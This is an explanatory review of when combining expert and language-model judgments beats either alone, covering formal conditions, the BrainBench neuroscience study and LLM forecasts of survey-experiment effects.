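# Human-AI complementarity in scientific prediction and evaluation

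## What it takes for a model and an expert to do better together

Human-AI complementarity means that combining a person's answer with a computer model's answer gives a more accurate judgment than either answer alone. Psychologists and computer scientists have looked for it in areas such as face recognition, medical imaging and sports prediction, and researchers have recently begun to look for it in science itself. Large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can guess how an experiment will come out, whether a published finding will hold up when another team repeats the study, or which of two research ideas will work better. Scientists make the same guesses whenever they pick a project or referee a paper. Experiments are slow and expensive, so better guesses are valuable, and it would be useful to know whether an expert's guess still adds anything when the model's is already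 available.

An item is a single question about one experiment, paper or research idea. If a model is right on 80% of a set of items and an expert is right on 65% of the same set, the model has superiority, meaning that it is more accurate on average. Keeping the expert might still raise accuracy to 85% if the expert knows the answers to some items the model gets wrong and there is a way to tell when. If the expert knows the answers only to items the model already gets right, accuracy will stay at 80%.

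### Better than both, or just better than before

Recent definitions mostly agree. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, describe complementarity as human-AI teams outperforming either humans alone or AI systems alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) puts the idea as an inequality:

L(team) < min{ L(expert), L(model) }

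L is the loss, which can be any measure of error averaged over the items. The minimum makes the condition demanding, because the team has to beat the better of the model and the expert.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, break complementarity, which they call synergy, into two requirements. The final decisions must be right more often than the person's alone (human augmentation) and more often than the model's alone (AI augmentation).

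Human augmentation is easy to achieve when the model is the better judge. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, the person can improve by copying the model every time, but then it is hard to say why the person is involved, except for legal or ethical reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized research on explainable AI on these grounds. Many studies had found that explanations made human-AI teams more accurate, but in all of them the model alone was significantly more accurate than the team.

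The two standards can be hard to tell apart in practice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave crowd workers 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence. Workers got 28.4% right unaided and 38.3% when they saw the model's two likeliest answers, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But the help raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right, and by only 5 points, which could be noise, on questions it got wrong. Most of the gain came from adopting the model's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

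In that experiment, people saw the model's output before deciding. With a combination rule, the expert and the model answer separately, and a fixed formula combines their answers, for instance by averaging their probabilities or taking the answer with the higher confidence. When a person does the combining, the result reflects both the information the model adds to what the person already knows and the distortion in how the person uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* separates these two effects. Someone may, for example, treat the model's agreement as new evidence when both relied on the same facts. People can also make a wrong final decision when their first judgment and the model were both right, which no sensible formula would do. This is one of the eight patterns of right and wrong answers that Campagner and colleagues list. A combination rule is therefore a cleaner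 test of whether the two sets of answers are worth combining.

### Informative confidence and different errors

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which combines judgments with a logistic regression, states two conditions that recur in this literature: each judge's confidence has to carry information about accuracy, and the judges have to err on different items. If the model and the expert fail on the same items, neither can correct the other. Even when they fail on different items, their errors can be corrected only if there is a way to tell whose answer to trust on each one.

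A model and an expert need a reason to make different errors. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), drawing on a taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues, warns against assuming that pairing a human with a model produces complementarity. Complementarity should have a concrete source, such as access to different information or a different understanding of how the world works. An expert who has run similar experiments is more likely to provide such a source than one who has read the same abstracts as the model.

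The confidence condition is often called "calibration", which is confusing because the word has two meanings. Yáñez and colleagues call a judge calibrated when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. Forecasters usually mean that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% turn out right. The property Yáñez and colleagues check is better called discrimination, meaning that confidence is higher on the items a judge gets right than on those it gets wrong.

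A judge can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose model A answers 100 questions, puts 70% on every answer, and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30 mistakes. Model B also gets 70 right. It puts 99% on fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and 90% on the other fifty, of which 25 are right. Both probabilities are much too high, but anyone with its track record can correct them to 90% and 50%, and send the second fifty questions to an expert.

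Xu and colleagues found model A's problem in a real model. They tried 39 ways of getting a confidence figure from GPT-5-mini on 306 transcripts, asking it to judge whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. After recalibration, one method's figures differed from the true frequencies by only about 5 percentage points on average. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one just 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Recalibration can't fix this because it only rescales the confidence figures, and these barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On 191 questions from a wider mix of tasks, their best method reached 81% on the same measure.

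Calibration still matters, because a rule that compares the two confidences directly works only if 80% means the same chance of being right for the expert and the model. But calibration is the easier of the two properties to fix afterwards, given enough past answers.

### The four cells

For questions with a right answer, a small table can show how the two judges' errors overlap. Each item falls into one of four cells: both right, only the model right, only the expert right, or both wrong. The table below shows the share of items in each cell if the model is right 80% of the time, the expert is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent.

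| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 52% | 28% |
| **Model wrong** | 13% | 7% |

Adding up every cell except "both wrong" gives 93%, the share of items that at least one of the two got right. This is the either-correct upper bound, and no method of choosing between their answers can exceed it. Other ways of combining their judgments can. As *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) observes, a person and a model that exchange information may settle on an option neither had proposed, and with numerical forecasts an average can beat both judges when one guesses too high and the other too low.

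The expert can improve on the model only on the 13% of items that the expert alone gets right. In real data, that share can be small. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini with the majority vote of several crowd workers on a broad set of questions. The model was right on 68.9% of items and the workers on 49.9%, but only the workers were right on 8.9%, so a perfect combination of the two would reach roughly 78%. Their best combination rule reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from zero. Xu and colleagues note that experts could change the picture, so the size of this share among lay people is weak evidence about scientists. The more general lesson is that a combination rule can capture very little of the possible gain. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) did find teams that beat both the person and the model, by about 3–4%, and attributed the modest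 gain to the small number of items that only one of the two could handle.

Suppose a rule chooses between the model's answer and the expert's on each item. Its gain over the model alone is the number of items where it replaces a wrong model answer with a right expert answer, minus the number where it replaces a right model answer with a wrong expert answer. If the rule can't distinguish these two cases and the model is more accurate overall, it should keep the model's answer every time.

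### A worked example

Now suppose each judge is confident on half of the items. The model is right on 95% of its confident items and 65% of the rest, which still averages to 80%. The expert is right on 80% of their confident items and 50% of the rest, which averages to 65%. Assume that each judge's accuracy depends only on that judge's own confidence, and that errors are otherwise independent. For each item, the rule takes the answer of the judge more likely to be right.

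Without item-level confidence, the rule can use only average accuracy. Because the model averages 80% and the expert 65%, the rule always chooses the model's answer, and the expert adds nothing.

When the rule uses confidence, the result depends on how much the model's confident half of the items overlaps with the expert's. Suppose first that the two are unrelated, so the items split into quarters. Where the model is confident, the rule uses its answer and gets 95%, whether or not the expert is also confident. Where neither is confident, it uses the model's answer, which is right 65% of the time against the expert's 50%. It uses the expert's answer only in the quarter where the expert is confident and the model is not, because there the expert gets 80% and the model 65%. The average of 95, 95, 65 and 80 is 83.75%, which is complementarity because it is higher than either achieves alone. In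 the bookkeeping above, the rule fixes 7 points' worth of model errors and discards 3.25 points' worth of correct model answers.

If the expert is instead confident on exactly the same items as the model, the model is more accurate both where they are confident (95% to 80%) and where they aren't (65% to 50%), so the pair stays at 80%. If the expert is confident exactly where the model isn't, the rule gives 95% accuracy on one half and 80% on the other, or 87.5% overall.

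| The expert's confident half | Both right | Only model right | Only expert right | Both wrong | Upper bound | Rule reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the model's | 54.25% | 25.75% | 10.75% | 9.25% | 90.75% | 80% |
| Unrelated to the model's | 52% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 93% | 83.75% |
| The opposite half | 49.75% | 30.25% | 15.25% | 4.75% | 95.25% | 87.5% |

The model and the expert are equally accurate in all three rows, and the either-correct bound varies by less than five points, but the rule's gain ranges from zero to 7.5 points. In the top row, the expert is right and the model is wrong on more than a tenth of the items, and the rule recovers none of them because nothing identifies which items they are. So a study that reports only how often the model and expert disagree, or only the either-correct bound, leaves out most of what determines whether combining them will work.

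The example depends on the expert's 80% accuracy holding wherever the expert is confident. Suppose instead that 80% is an average of 100% where the model is also confident and 60% where the model is unsure. The expert's confidence is as well calibrated as before, but the rule now uses the expert's answer in the quarter of cases where the expert gets 60% and the model would have got 65%. The pair's accuracy drops to 78.75%, which is worse than the model alone.

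Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved a general version of this. When two or more judges give calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no questions, any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into an answer will in some situation do worse than the least accurate judge, unless the rule in effect always defers to the same judge. The only exception is when a judge is completely certain, because calibrated probabilities of 0 or 1 are always right and so are safe to defer to. A stated 95% isn't enough, since it may be far off on exactly the items where the other judge disagrees. The result is about guarantees and doesn't mean that combinations usually fail. Peng and colleagues name two things that make them work: independent predictions and data on how the judges behave jointly. We can't assume that an expert and a model are independent,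 so combining them well depends on having that data.

### Where the formal conditions come from

Much of the formal work on these conditions goes back to *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022). An earlier paper, *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers), combined a model's probabilities with only a person's label. The 2022 study added the person's confidence and, more importantly, the correlation between the person and the model.

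The data came from 145 people and five image-recognition networks that sorted 1,200 photographs, each at four levels of distortion, into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. In the statistical model, each judge, human or network, has a hidden score for every category. The score is higher on average for the true category, with random noise added. The noise in the person's scores has a correlation ρ with the noise in the network's. The network outputs its scores as probabilities, but the person's scores have to be inferred from the chosen label and the confidence rating. Photographs with known answers are used to estimate how accurate each judge is, how large ρ is and how confidence ratings relate to scores. Bayes' rule then converts a new pair of answers into a probability for each category.

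An idealised version of this has a neat solution. Let h and m be the strengths of the human and the machine, that is, how far the true category stands out from the noise. The accuracy of the pair rises with a combined strength r, where

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

If a machine has strength 1.5, a human has strength 1, and their noise is uncorrelated, their combined strength r is 1.80. It falls to 1.56 when the correlation is 0.4. At 0.67, which is the human's strength divided by the machine's, r is 1.5 and the human adds nothing. The weaker the human is relative to the machine, the less correlation is needed to eliminate the gain.

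Steyvers and colleagues, however, use a different definition of complementarity from the usual one, requiring a human-machine pair to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. Two machines of strength 1.5 whose noise correlates at 0.7 have a combined strength of 1.63, so the mixed pair with r = 1.56 fails this test even though it beats its better member. Steyvers and colleagues report that complementarity appears only in a relatively narrow band, where human and machine accuracy are fairly close, but the band is narrow because they compare the mixed pair with other pairs. That comparison is sensible for anyone who could run a second model instead of paying an expert, but it doesn't test whether the expert improves on the model.

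The photographs showed the pattern the theory requires. For the less distorted images, the estimated correlation was around 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. On the most distorted images, human-machine pairs got 63.6% right using labels alone, and 74.8% using confidence from both sides and a correction for the categories each judge tends to mix up. The network's confidence contributed more than the person's, probably because it covered all 16 categories while the person gave one rating.

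All of this presumes that someone has already measured how good the machine is and how its errors relate to the human's. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out what happens otherwise. If the decision maker knows the joint behaviour of both forecasts, any information in the model's forecast that the expert's lacks will help. Now suppose the model's accuracy is unknown, and the expert will assume only that its forecasts have at least some covariance δ with the truth. Let γ be the largest covariance that the two forecasters' errors might have. A weight on the model's forecast that is sure to help exists only if

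γ < δ × (the share of the variance in the expert's forecasts that is noise)

This always holds if the errors are uncorrelated or run in opposite directions. The more strongly they run in the same direction, the better the model, or the worse the expert, has to be. Even then, the guarantee covers only an improvement on the expert alone, which is human augmentation rather than complementarity. Byun and Wilder think scientists often don't know how good a model's forecasts are, because they can easily ask it to forecast many experiments but have to run the experiments to check the forecasts.

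## Predicting neuroscience results: the BrainBench studies

BrainBench is a set of test questions about neuroscience experiments whose results were already published, but probably too recently for language models to have learned them. Forecasts can therefore be checked without running new experiments. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built it for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), which compared language models with neuroscientists. Yáñez and colleagues then used some of the same answers to test whether an expert and a model together would have done better than the model alone. The experts never saw the models' answers, so this tests a rule for combining answers, not how well people use advice.

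### How the test works

Each BrainBench item shows two versions of an abstract, and the task is to pick the real one. One is the original abstract of a paper that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. The other has the same background and methods but different results. It might replace "decreases" with "increases", for example, or swap the roles of two brain regions.

The altered abstract has to be wrong about the brain without contradicting itself, or test-takers could spot it by logic alone. Neuroscientists on the project wrote 200 items this way, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote another 100. GPT-4's instructions listed mistakes from its earlier attempts, such as edits that contradicted the abstract's conclusion. Human experts and GPT-4 then checked all the items.

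Picking the real abstract is easier than forecasting a result from scratch, since there are only two options and one of them is true. The background of an abstract may also hint at the result in a way that a research proposal wouldn't, because scientists write it after they know how the experiment came out. The experts and the models saw the same hints, but the models may have been better at using them.

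Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and a newsletter, and kept the 171 who passed checks on attention and honesty. Most were doctoral students, postdocs or academic staff, with an average of ten years' experience in the field. Each judged nine items, six written by people and three by GPT-4, and rated their confidence and expertise on each using sliders. The researchers excluded any answer where the expert recognised the abstract or took less than five seconds.

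On the 200 human-written items, the experts were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the experts. The models came from four openly available families released in 2022 and 2023 (Galactica, Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral), and the small ones did about as well as the large ones.

Neuroscience is a big field, and most of the participants may have been judging work outside their own area. When Luo and colleagues kept only the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy rose to just 66.2%, but that fifth included ratings as low as about 50 on a 100-point slider. BrainBench is therefore good evidence of how well neuroscientists judge neuroscience in general, but it provides little evidence about specialists judging experiments like their own, who are the people most likely to know something a model doesn't.

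### How a model answers without being asked

The models did not answer in words. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how improbable the model found the tokens that actually came next:

PPL = exp( −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here t is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. If the model assigned every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model.

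Luo and colleagues ran the two versions of each abstract through the model separately and counted the one with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. They used the difference between the two perplexities as the measure of its confidence. If the perplexities were 9.8 and 10.1, the model would choose the first version with a confidence of 0.3.

Neither that 0.3 nor an expert's slider rating is a probability, so the BrainBench studies could test only discrimination, which they call calibration. Luo and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence, divided them into 20 bins, and checked whether accuracy rose from the least to the most confident bin. It did for all 15 models and for the experts.

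### Had the models seen the abstracts before?

If a model's training data included the real abstract, the model would assign that version a higher probability, and a high score would show memory rather than prediction. For three of the four model families, the training data ended in 2022, before the journal published any of these papers. But scientists often post drafts online months before publication, so the training data could still include some of the abstracts.

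In the first of several further checks, Luo and colleagues compared perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. A text that is hard to compress but very predictable to a model was probably in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. However, the check seems unable to detect a text that appeared only once in the training data. For models with known training data, scientific articles inside the training set looked much the same as articles outside it. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store such articles as general patterns instead of word for word. That may be right, but a check that was too insensitive would give the same result.

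The second check used publication dates. Papers from early 2023 are more likely than those from late 2023 to have had a draft online in 2022, so memorisation should make them easier. Luo and colleagues found no such trend in the three largest models, with correlations between publication date and difficulty all between −0.03 and 0.03.

The third check is the most convincing. Luo and colleagues trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench abstracts, so these models couldn't have seen the answers. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 63%, the same as the experts. One with 774 million scored 72%. That is well below the 81% in the main test, but the models there were far larger, with at least 6.7 billion parameters. Models can therefore beat the experts without having memorized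 the answers, although a little memorization might still have helped the larger ones.

The models' scores depended on fitting the results to the particular background and methods. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, and they also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other papers in the same subfield. If they had only been detecting clumsy editing in the altered sentences, they should have done nearly as well without the surrounding text.

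### Putting the judgments together

For the team analysis, Yáñez and colleagues used the 100 items that GPT-4 had written. Each of the 171 experts had seen three of these, which left 503 judgments after exclusions, between two and nine per item. The machines were the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

The combination rule is a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning evidence into a probability. For one expert and one model it is

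p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β_H·x_H + β_M·x_M))

where p is the probability that the first of the two abstracts is the real one. The term x_H carries both the expert's choice and the expert's confidence. Its size is the slider rating, and its sign is positive if the expert chose the first abstract and negative if the expert chose the second. The term x_M does the same for the model, using the gap in perplexity. The weights β_H and β_M set how much each judge's confidence counts, and fitting the regression means finding the weights that make the known answers as probable as possible. β₀ should be close to zero, because it is arbitrary which abstract comes first. To add another model to the team, one adds another term.

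As an invented example, suppose the fitted weights were 0.02 for the expert and 2 for the model. The expert picks the first abstract with a confidence of 90, which contributes +1.8. The model's choice is the second, with a perplexity gap of 0.3, which contributes −0.6. The sum is +1.2, so p is 77% and the team chooses the first abstract. If the expert's confidence had been only 10, the sum would have been −0.4, p would have been 40%, and the team would have chosen the second.

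The weights also account for the different units of slider points and perplexity gaps. A judge whose confidence is only weakly related to accuracy gets a small weight.

Testing a rule on the same items used to fit it can make the rule look better than it is. Yáñez and colleagues therefore set aside one item at a time, along with every expert judgment on it, fitted the weights on the other 99 items, and applied them to the item they had set aside. Doing this for all 100 items gave 503 test predictions per team. As a further check, they shuffled the judges' answers at random, and accuracy fell to about chance.

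### What adding an expert did

Yáñez and colleagues found that adding an expert improved all seven possible combinations of three models: each model alone, each pair and all three together. This meets the strict definition of complementarity because the models were already more accurate than the experts.

Pairing a model with an expert also worked better than pairing it with a second model. This is a harder test, similar to the one Steyvers and colleagues proposed for photographs. However, the models all came from the same family, which probably made combining them less useful.

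The paper plots the team accuracies without printing the values, so the direction of the improvement is more reliable than any precise estimate of its size. The experts' own accuracy was 69.8% (351 of 503 judgments), which can be calculated from the breakdown by confidence that Yáñez and colleagues gave in an earlier version.

The p-value below 0.0001 for the comparison between teams with and without an expert overstates the evidence, because the test treats each team's accuracy as a separate observation. All the teams were tested on the same 100 abstracts, and every team with a human in it drew on the same 503 judgments, so the seven improvements are closer to one result than to seven independent ones. A model also gives the same answer to an item whichever expert it is paired with, so its accuracy rests on 100 answers, not 503. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on 100 answers is 4 percentage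 points. The gain from adding an expert should have a smaller standard error because both teams face the same items, but a test on new abstracts would still be useful.

The human in each team was a single expert, usually not a specialist in the topic. Averaging the judgments of the two to nine people who assessed each item would probably have made a stronger partner.

### Why the expert's confidence was needed

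Yáñez and colleagues then repeated the analysis with every confidence set to 1, so that only the choices counted. Overall accuracy fell, and teams with an expert no longer reliably beat teams without one. In its summary of the work, *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior says more bluntly that adding a human helped on BrainBench only when the rule included confidence ratings.

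The worked example in the previous section shows why for a team of two. Without confidence, the rule picks the answer of the more accurate judge in every disagreement, so a team of one expert and one better model always gives the model's answer. In a bigger team, the expert has the much smaller role of breaking ties between two models.

Confidence lets the expert win some of the disagreements. To see how informative the experts' confidence was, Yáñez and colleagues split the slider into thirds:

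| Expert's confidence | Judgments | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 33) | 174 | 63.2% |
| Moderate (34 to 66) | 185 | 66.5% |
| High (above 66) | 144 | 81.9% |

Experts' confidence was informative almost only when it was high. The difference in accuracy between low and moderate confidence is small enough to be noise, but highly confident experts were right about as often as a typical model on the human-written items. Much of the experts' useful input probably came from those 144 high-confidence judgments, a little under 30% of the total.

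The table also shows a possible flaw in the formula. An expert with a rating of 10 gets a ninth of the influence of an expert with a rating of 90, even though experts with low ratings still perform well above chance. Yáñez and colleagues tried adding a setting that can flatten the confidence scale, so that unsure judges count for more. Neither this nor adding terms for interactions between the judges changed accuracy. With 100 items, there isn't much data for fitting a more complicated rule.

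Confidence isn't always this important. Yáñez and colleagues also applied their method to the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used, and found that adding a person improved the machine teams whether or not the rule used confidence. They attribute this to the image networks giving high probabilities to nearly everything, so that their confidence carried little information. The number of options may also matter. With 16 categories of photograph, a rule can learn that people are better at recognising some kinds of object and networks at others. It can't do this when the options are just a first and a second abstract.

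### Did they find the same items hard?

The other condition for complementarity is that the expert and the model make different errors. The BrainBench papers measure this by how closely two judges agree on which items are difficult. An item is easy for a model if the altered abstract has a much higher perplexity than the real one, and hard if the gap is small or the real abstract has the higher perplexity. For experts, the papers measure difficulty by the share who got the item right. The correlation between two difficulty rankings is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

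Luo and colleagues report these correlations for both sets of items, averaged over all the models they tested:

| | Items by neuroscientists | Items by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 200 | 100 |
| Expert judgments | 1,011 | 503 |
| Expert accuracy | 63.4% | 69.8% |
| Correlation between two models | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Correlation between a model and the experts | 0.15 | 0.27 |

Very similar items were difficult for all the models, both within Llama 2 and across families, so pairing a model with one from another company would probably not have worked much better than pairing it with one from the same family. The experts found different items hard, which explains how adding a less accurate human could improve the results more than adding a more accurate model.

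The correlations with experts are likely to be too low, though, because each item had only about five expert judgments. If experts in general would get an item right 70% of the time, a group of five could easily score two or five out of five, and this noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The models' perplexities have no such noise. As a rough guide, if the items' true difficulty for experts varied with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an observed correlation of 0.27 would correspond to a real one of about 0.37, which is still less than half the correlation between two models.

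### Comparison with the Bayesian method

The regression is a simplification of the Bayesian method that Steyvers and colleagues developed, yet it was significantly more accurate when Yáñez and colleagues compared the two on six teams of two, three with an expert and three without. It also runs in seconds, while they report that the Bayesian method takes 12 to 13 days.

They suggest that the Bayesian method lost information because it needs confidence in a few discrete levels. Splitting the ratings into thirds to meet this requirement treats a rating of 67 the same as a rating of 100. The method may also have done worse because it estimates its parameters by random sampling, and the settings in the earlier version kept only 25 samples from each of three runs, which is very few. The comparison is therefore a good argument for the regression as a practical tool, but weak evidence that the regression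 uses the judgments better in principle.

### Would an expert still help a much stronger model?

Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models and items that narrowed the gap between models and experts. They used Llama 2, which was not the best performer on BrainBench, and chose the chat versions, which Luo and colleagues had found to be a few points less accurate than the base versions. They also chose the GPT-4 items because the gap was smaller there. They explain that a vastly better teammate could leave the expert with nothing to add. A team would not improve a model that is never wrong, and they expect this case to become more relevant if models keep improving.

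The team analysis doesn't cover the human-written items, on which the experts were 18 points behind the average model. The gap was narrower on the GPT-4 items, which should make it easier to gain from combining experts and models. Experts and models also agreed more about which of the GPT-4 items were hard, as the table above shows. That should make it more difficult to gain from combining them, but the narrower gap probably mattered more.

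The formula for combined strength in the previous section roughly shows what happens as models improve. This example assumes that an expert is right 69.8% of the time, that each judge's confidence perfectly reflects the strength of its evidence, and that the noise correlation is either zero or 0.2. The value of 0.2 lies between the two difficulty correlations for experts and models, though a difficulty correlation doesn't measure quite the same thing as a noise correlation.

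| Model alone | With expert, correlation 0 | With expert, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80.2% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| 90% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

The expert adds between two and five points to a model about as good as the one Yáñez and colleagues used. The expert adds less than one point to a model that is 95% accurate, and almost nothing if the two are even modestly correlated. An experiment with 100 items could not detect a gain that small. These numbers come from an idealised calculation, not from data, but they suggest that the BrainBench result depends heavily on the gap between model and expert being narrow.

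An expert could stay useful for longer if the model's uncertainty were concentrated in a few items, rather than spread smoothly over all of them as the calculation assumes. Suppose a model is right on 95% of items overall but on only 60% of a particular tenth, and its low confidence identifies that tenth. If an expert were right on 69.8% of those items, giving them to the expert would raise overall accuracy to about 96%. This requires the expert to do as well on the model's hardest items as on the rest, but the positive correlations in difficulty suggest that experts would do somewhat worse.

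No one seems to have published a repeat of the team analysis with models from 2025 or 2026. The final version by Yáñez and colleagues appeared in November 2025 and still uses Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Recent models may well have been trained on the 2023 abstracts, so a repeat would need new abstracts and new expert judgments. It would also need a different measure of confidence for many commercial models, because calculating perplexity requires access to the model's internal probabilities. Researchers could instead ask the model how confident it is, but Luo and colleagues warn that these answers may be less reliable.

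## Survey experiments and event forecasts: do models repeat the experts' errors?

BrainBench offers two answers per item, so a judge can only be right or wrong. Many scientific forecasts are numbers, such as how much a message will change support for a policy, and these can be too high or too low. If the expert and the model both guess too high, averaging their forecasts leaves most of the error.

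Researchers have compared numerical forecasts from people and language models mostly on the size of effects in survey experiments and on the probability of public events, such as election results or changes in share prices.

### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text, and ask everyone the same questions. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict such effects. They collected 70 experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, all preregistered, meaning the experimenters had filed their plans in advance. The version published in *Nature* covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The 2024 working paper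 also covered 70 experiments, but with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.

The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the participants. They gave it a description of a hypothetical respondent, the text that one group had read and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for a representative range of respondents in each group, then subtracted one group's average answer from the other's. For example, if simulated readers of an article averaged 4.1 on a seven-point scale and simulated people who had read nothing averaged 3.7, the predicted effect would be 0.4 points.

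In the working paper, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result. The published version also found high correlations for unpublished studies, and for well-known models that anyone can download.

The working paper described GPT-4 as equalling or surpassing human forecasters. The published version more modestly describes its accuracy as similar to that of pooled human forecasts, which average many people's guesses. It also expands the second archive, which covers megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments at once), from nine studies with 346 effects to 15 with 606. Correlations were lower in this archive, but comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

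Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, also found that GPT-4 predicted results about as well as experts, in one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The combined forecasts of 119 experts had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects, and GPT-4's had 0.89. The older GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07, so one model's performance may be a poor guide to another's.

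### Predictions twice too large

A correlation doesn't change if someone multiplies every prediction by ten, so it can hide large errors of scale. Steve Bickley, an economics researcher at Queensland University of Technology, reports in an account of the published study that GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice the size of the real ones.

This is a bigger problem than a correlation of 0.85 suggests, because mean squared error (the average of the squared misses), unlike correlation, depends on the scale of the predictions. If the best correction is to halve every prediction, the uncorrected predictions have the same mean squared error as a forecast of no effect in every experiment. In the simplest case, if the true effect is 2, predictions of 4 and 0 both miss by 2. Halving the predictions would remove about 72% of that error (0.85 squared), provided the average effect is close to zero.

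Researchers can use the raw predictions to find which of ten messages works best, because halving them all leaves the ranking unchanged, but they can't use them to choose a sample size. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who planned for twice the true effect would recruit only a quarter of the people required.

Simulated respondents exaggerate other differences too. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), from the Pew Research Center, found that they tend to overstate gaps between demographic groups and to make some opinions look nearly universal. This is only a guess, but a model may answer as the typical member of a group would, while many real people skim the text or disagree with their group. That would inflate both kinds of difference.

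### What the combined forecast achieved

Bickley reports that averaging or otherwise combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts gave more accurate results than either source alone, which meets the definition of complementarity. Bickley doesn't give the size of the gain. Byun and Wilder similarly read the working paper as confirming that the human and model forecasts each contain independent information about the true effects.

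A pooled forecast is harder to beat than one person's forecast, because pooling cancels individual errors and keeps shared ones. Suppose each person's error has a common part with variance 1 and a personal part with variance 3, while the model's error has the same common part plus an independent part with variance 1. The model's error variance is then 2 and a single person's is 4. The best weighted average of the two forecasts has an error variance of 1.75, so adding the person's forecast improves on the model alone.

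When the average of 119 people replaces the single person, personal errors almost vanish and the pool's variance is about 1.03. Adding the model lowers that variance by less than 0.001, because the model's errors are now roughly the pool's errors plus noise. Averaging alone doubles the correlation between human and model errors, from 0.35 to 0.70.

If GPT-4 had been like the model in this example, combining it with a large pool would have produced almost no gain. The reported gain suggests that GPT-4 avoided some mistakes that people tended to share. This gain is weaker evidence about experts, because GPT-4 was compared with human forecasters in general on the 70 survey experiments and with experts on the megastudies.

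### How much correlation a weighted average can bear

For numerical forecasts, error correlation is the correlation between two forecasters' errors across items. It is positive if they tend to miss in the same direction and negative if one tends to be too high where the other is too low.

Suppose two forecasters are unbiased, so that their errors average zero. Their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, with σ₁ the smaller, and correlation ρ. If the weaker forecaster gets weight w and the better one gets 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

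(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

The weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

This is positive only if ρ is below σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller spread to the larger, much as in the formula for photographs in the first section. With spreads of 1 and 1.5, the limit is 0.67:

| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker forecast | Error variance with that weight | Error variance of a plain average |
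|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | −0.64 | 0.78 | 1.49 |

The better forecaster alone has a variance of 1. A plain average already has a higher variance than that at a correlation of 0.5, so someone without data for choosing weights could easily lose accuracy by averaging.

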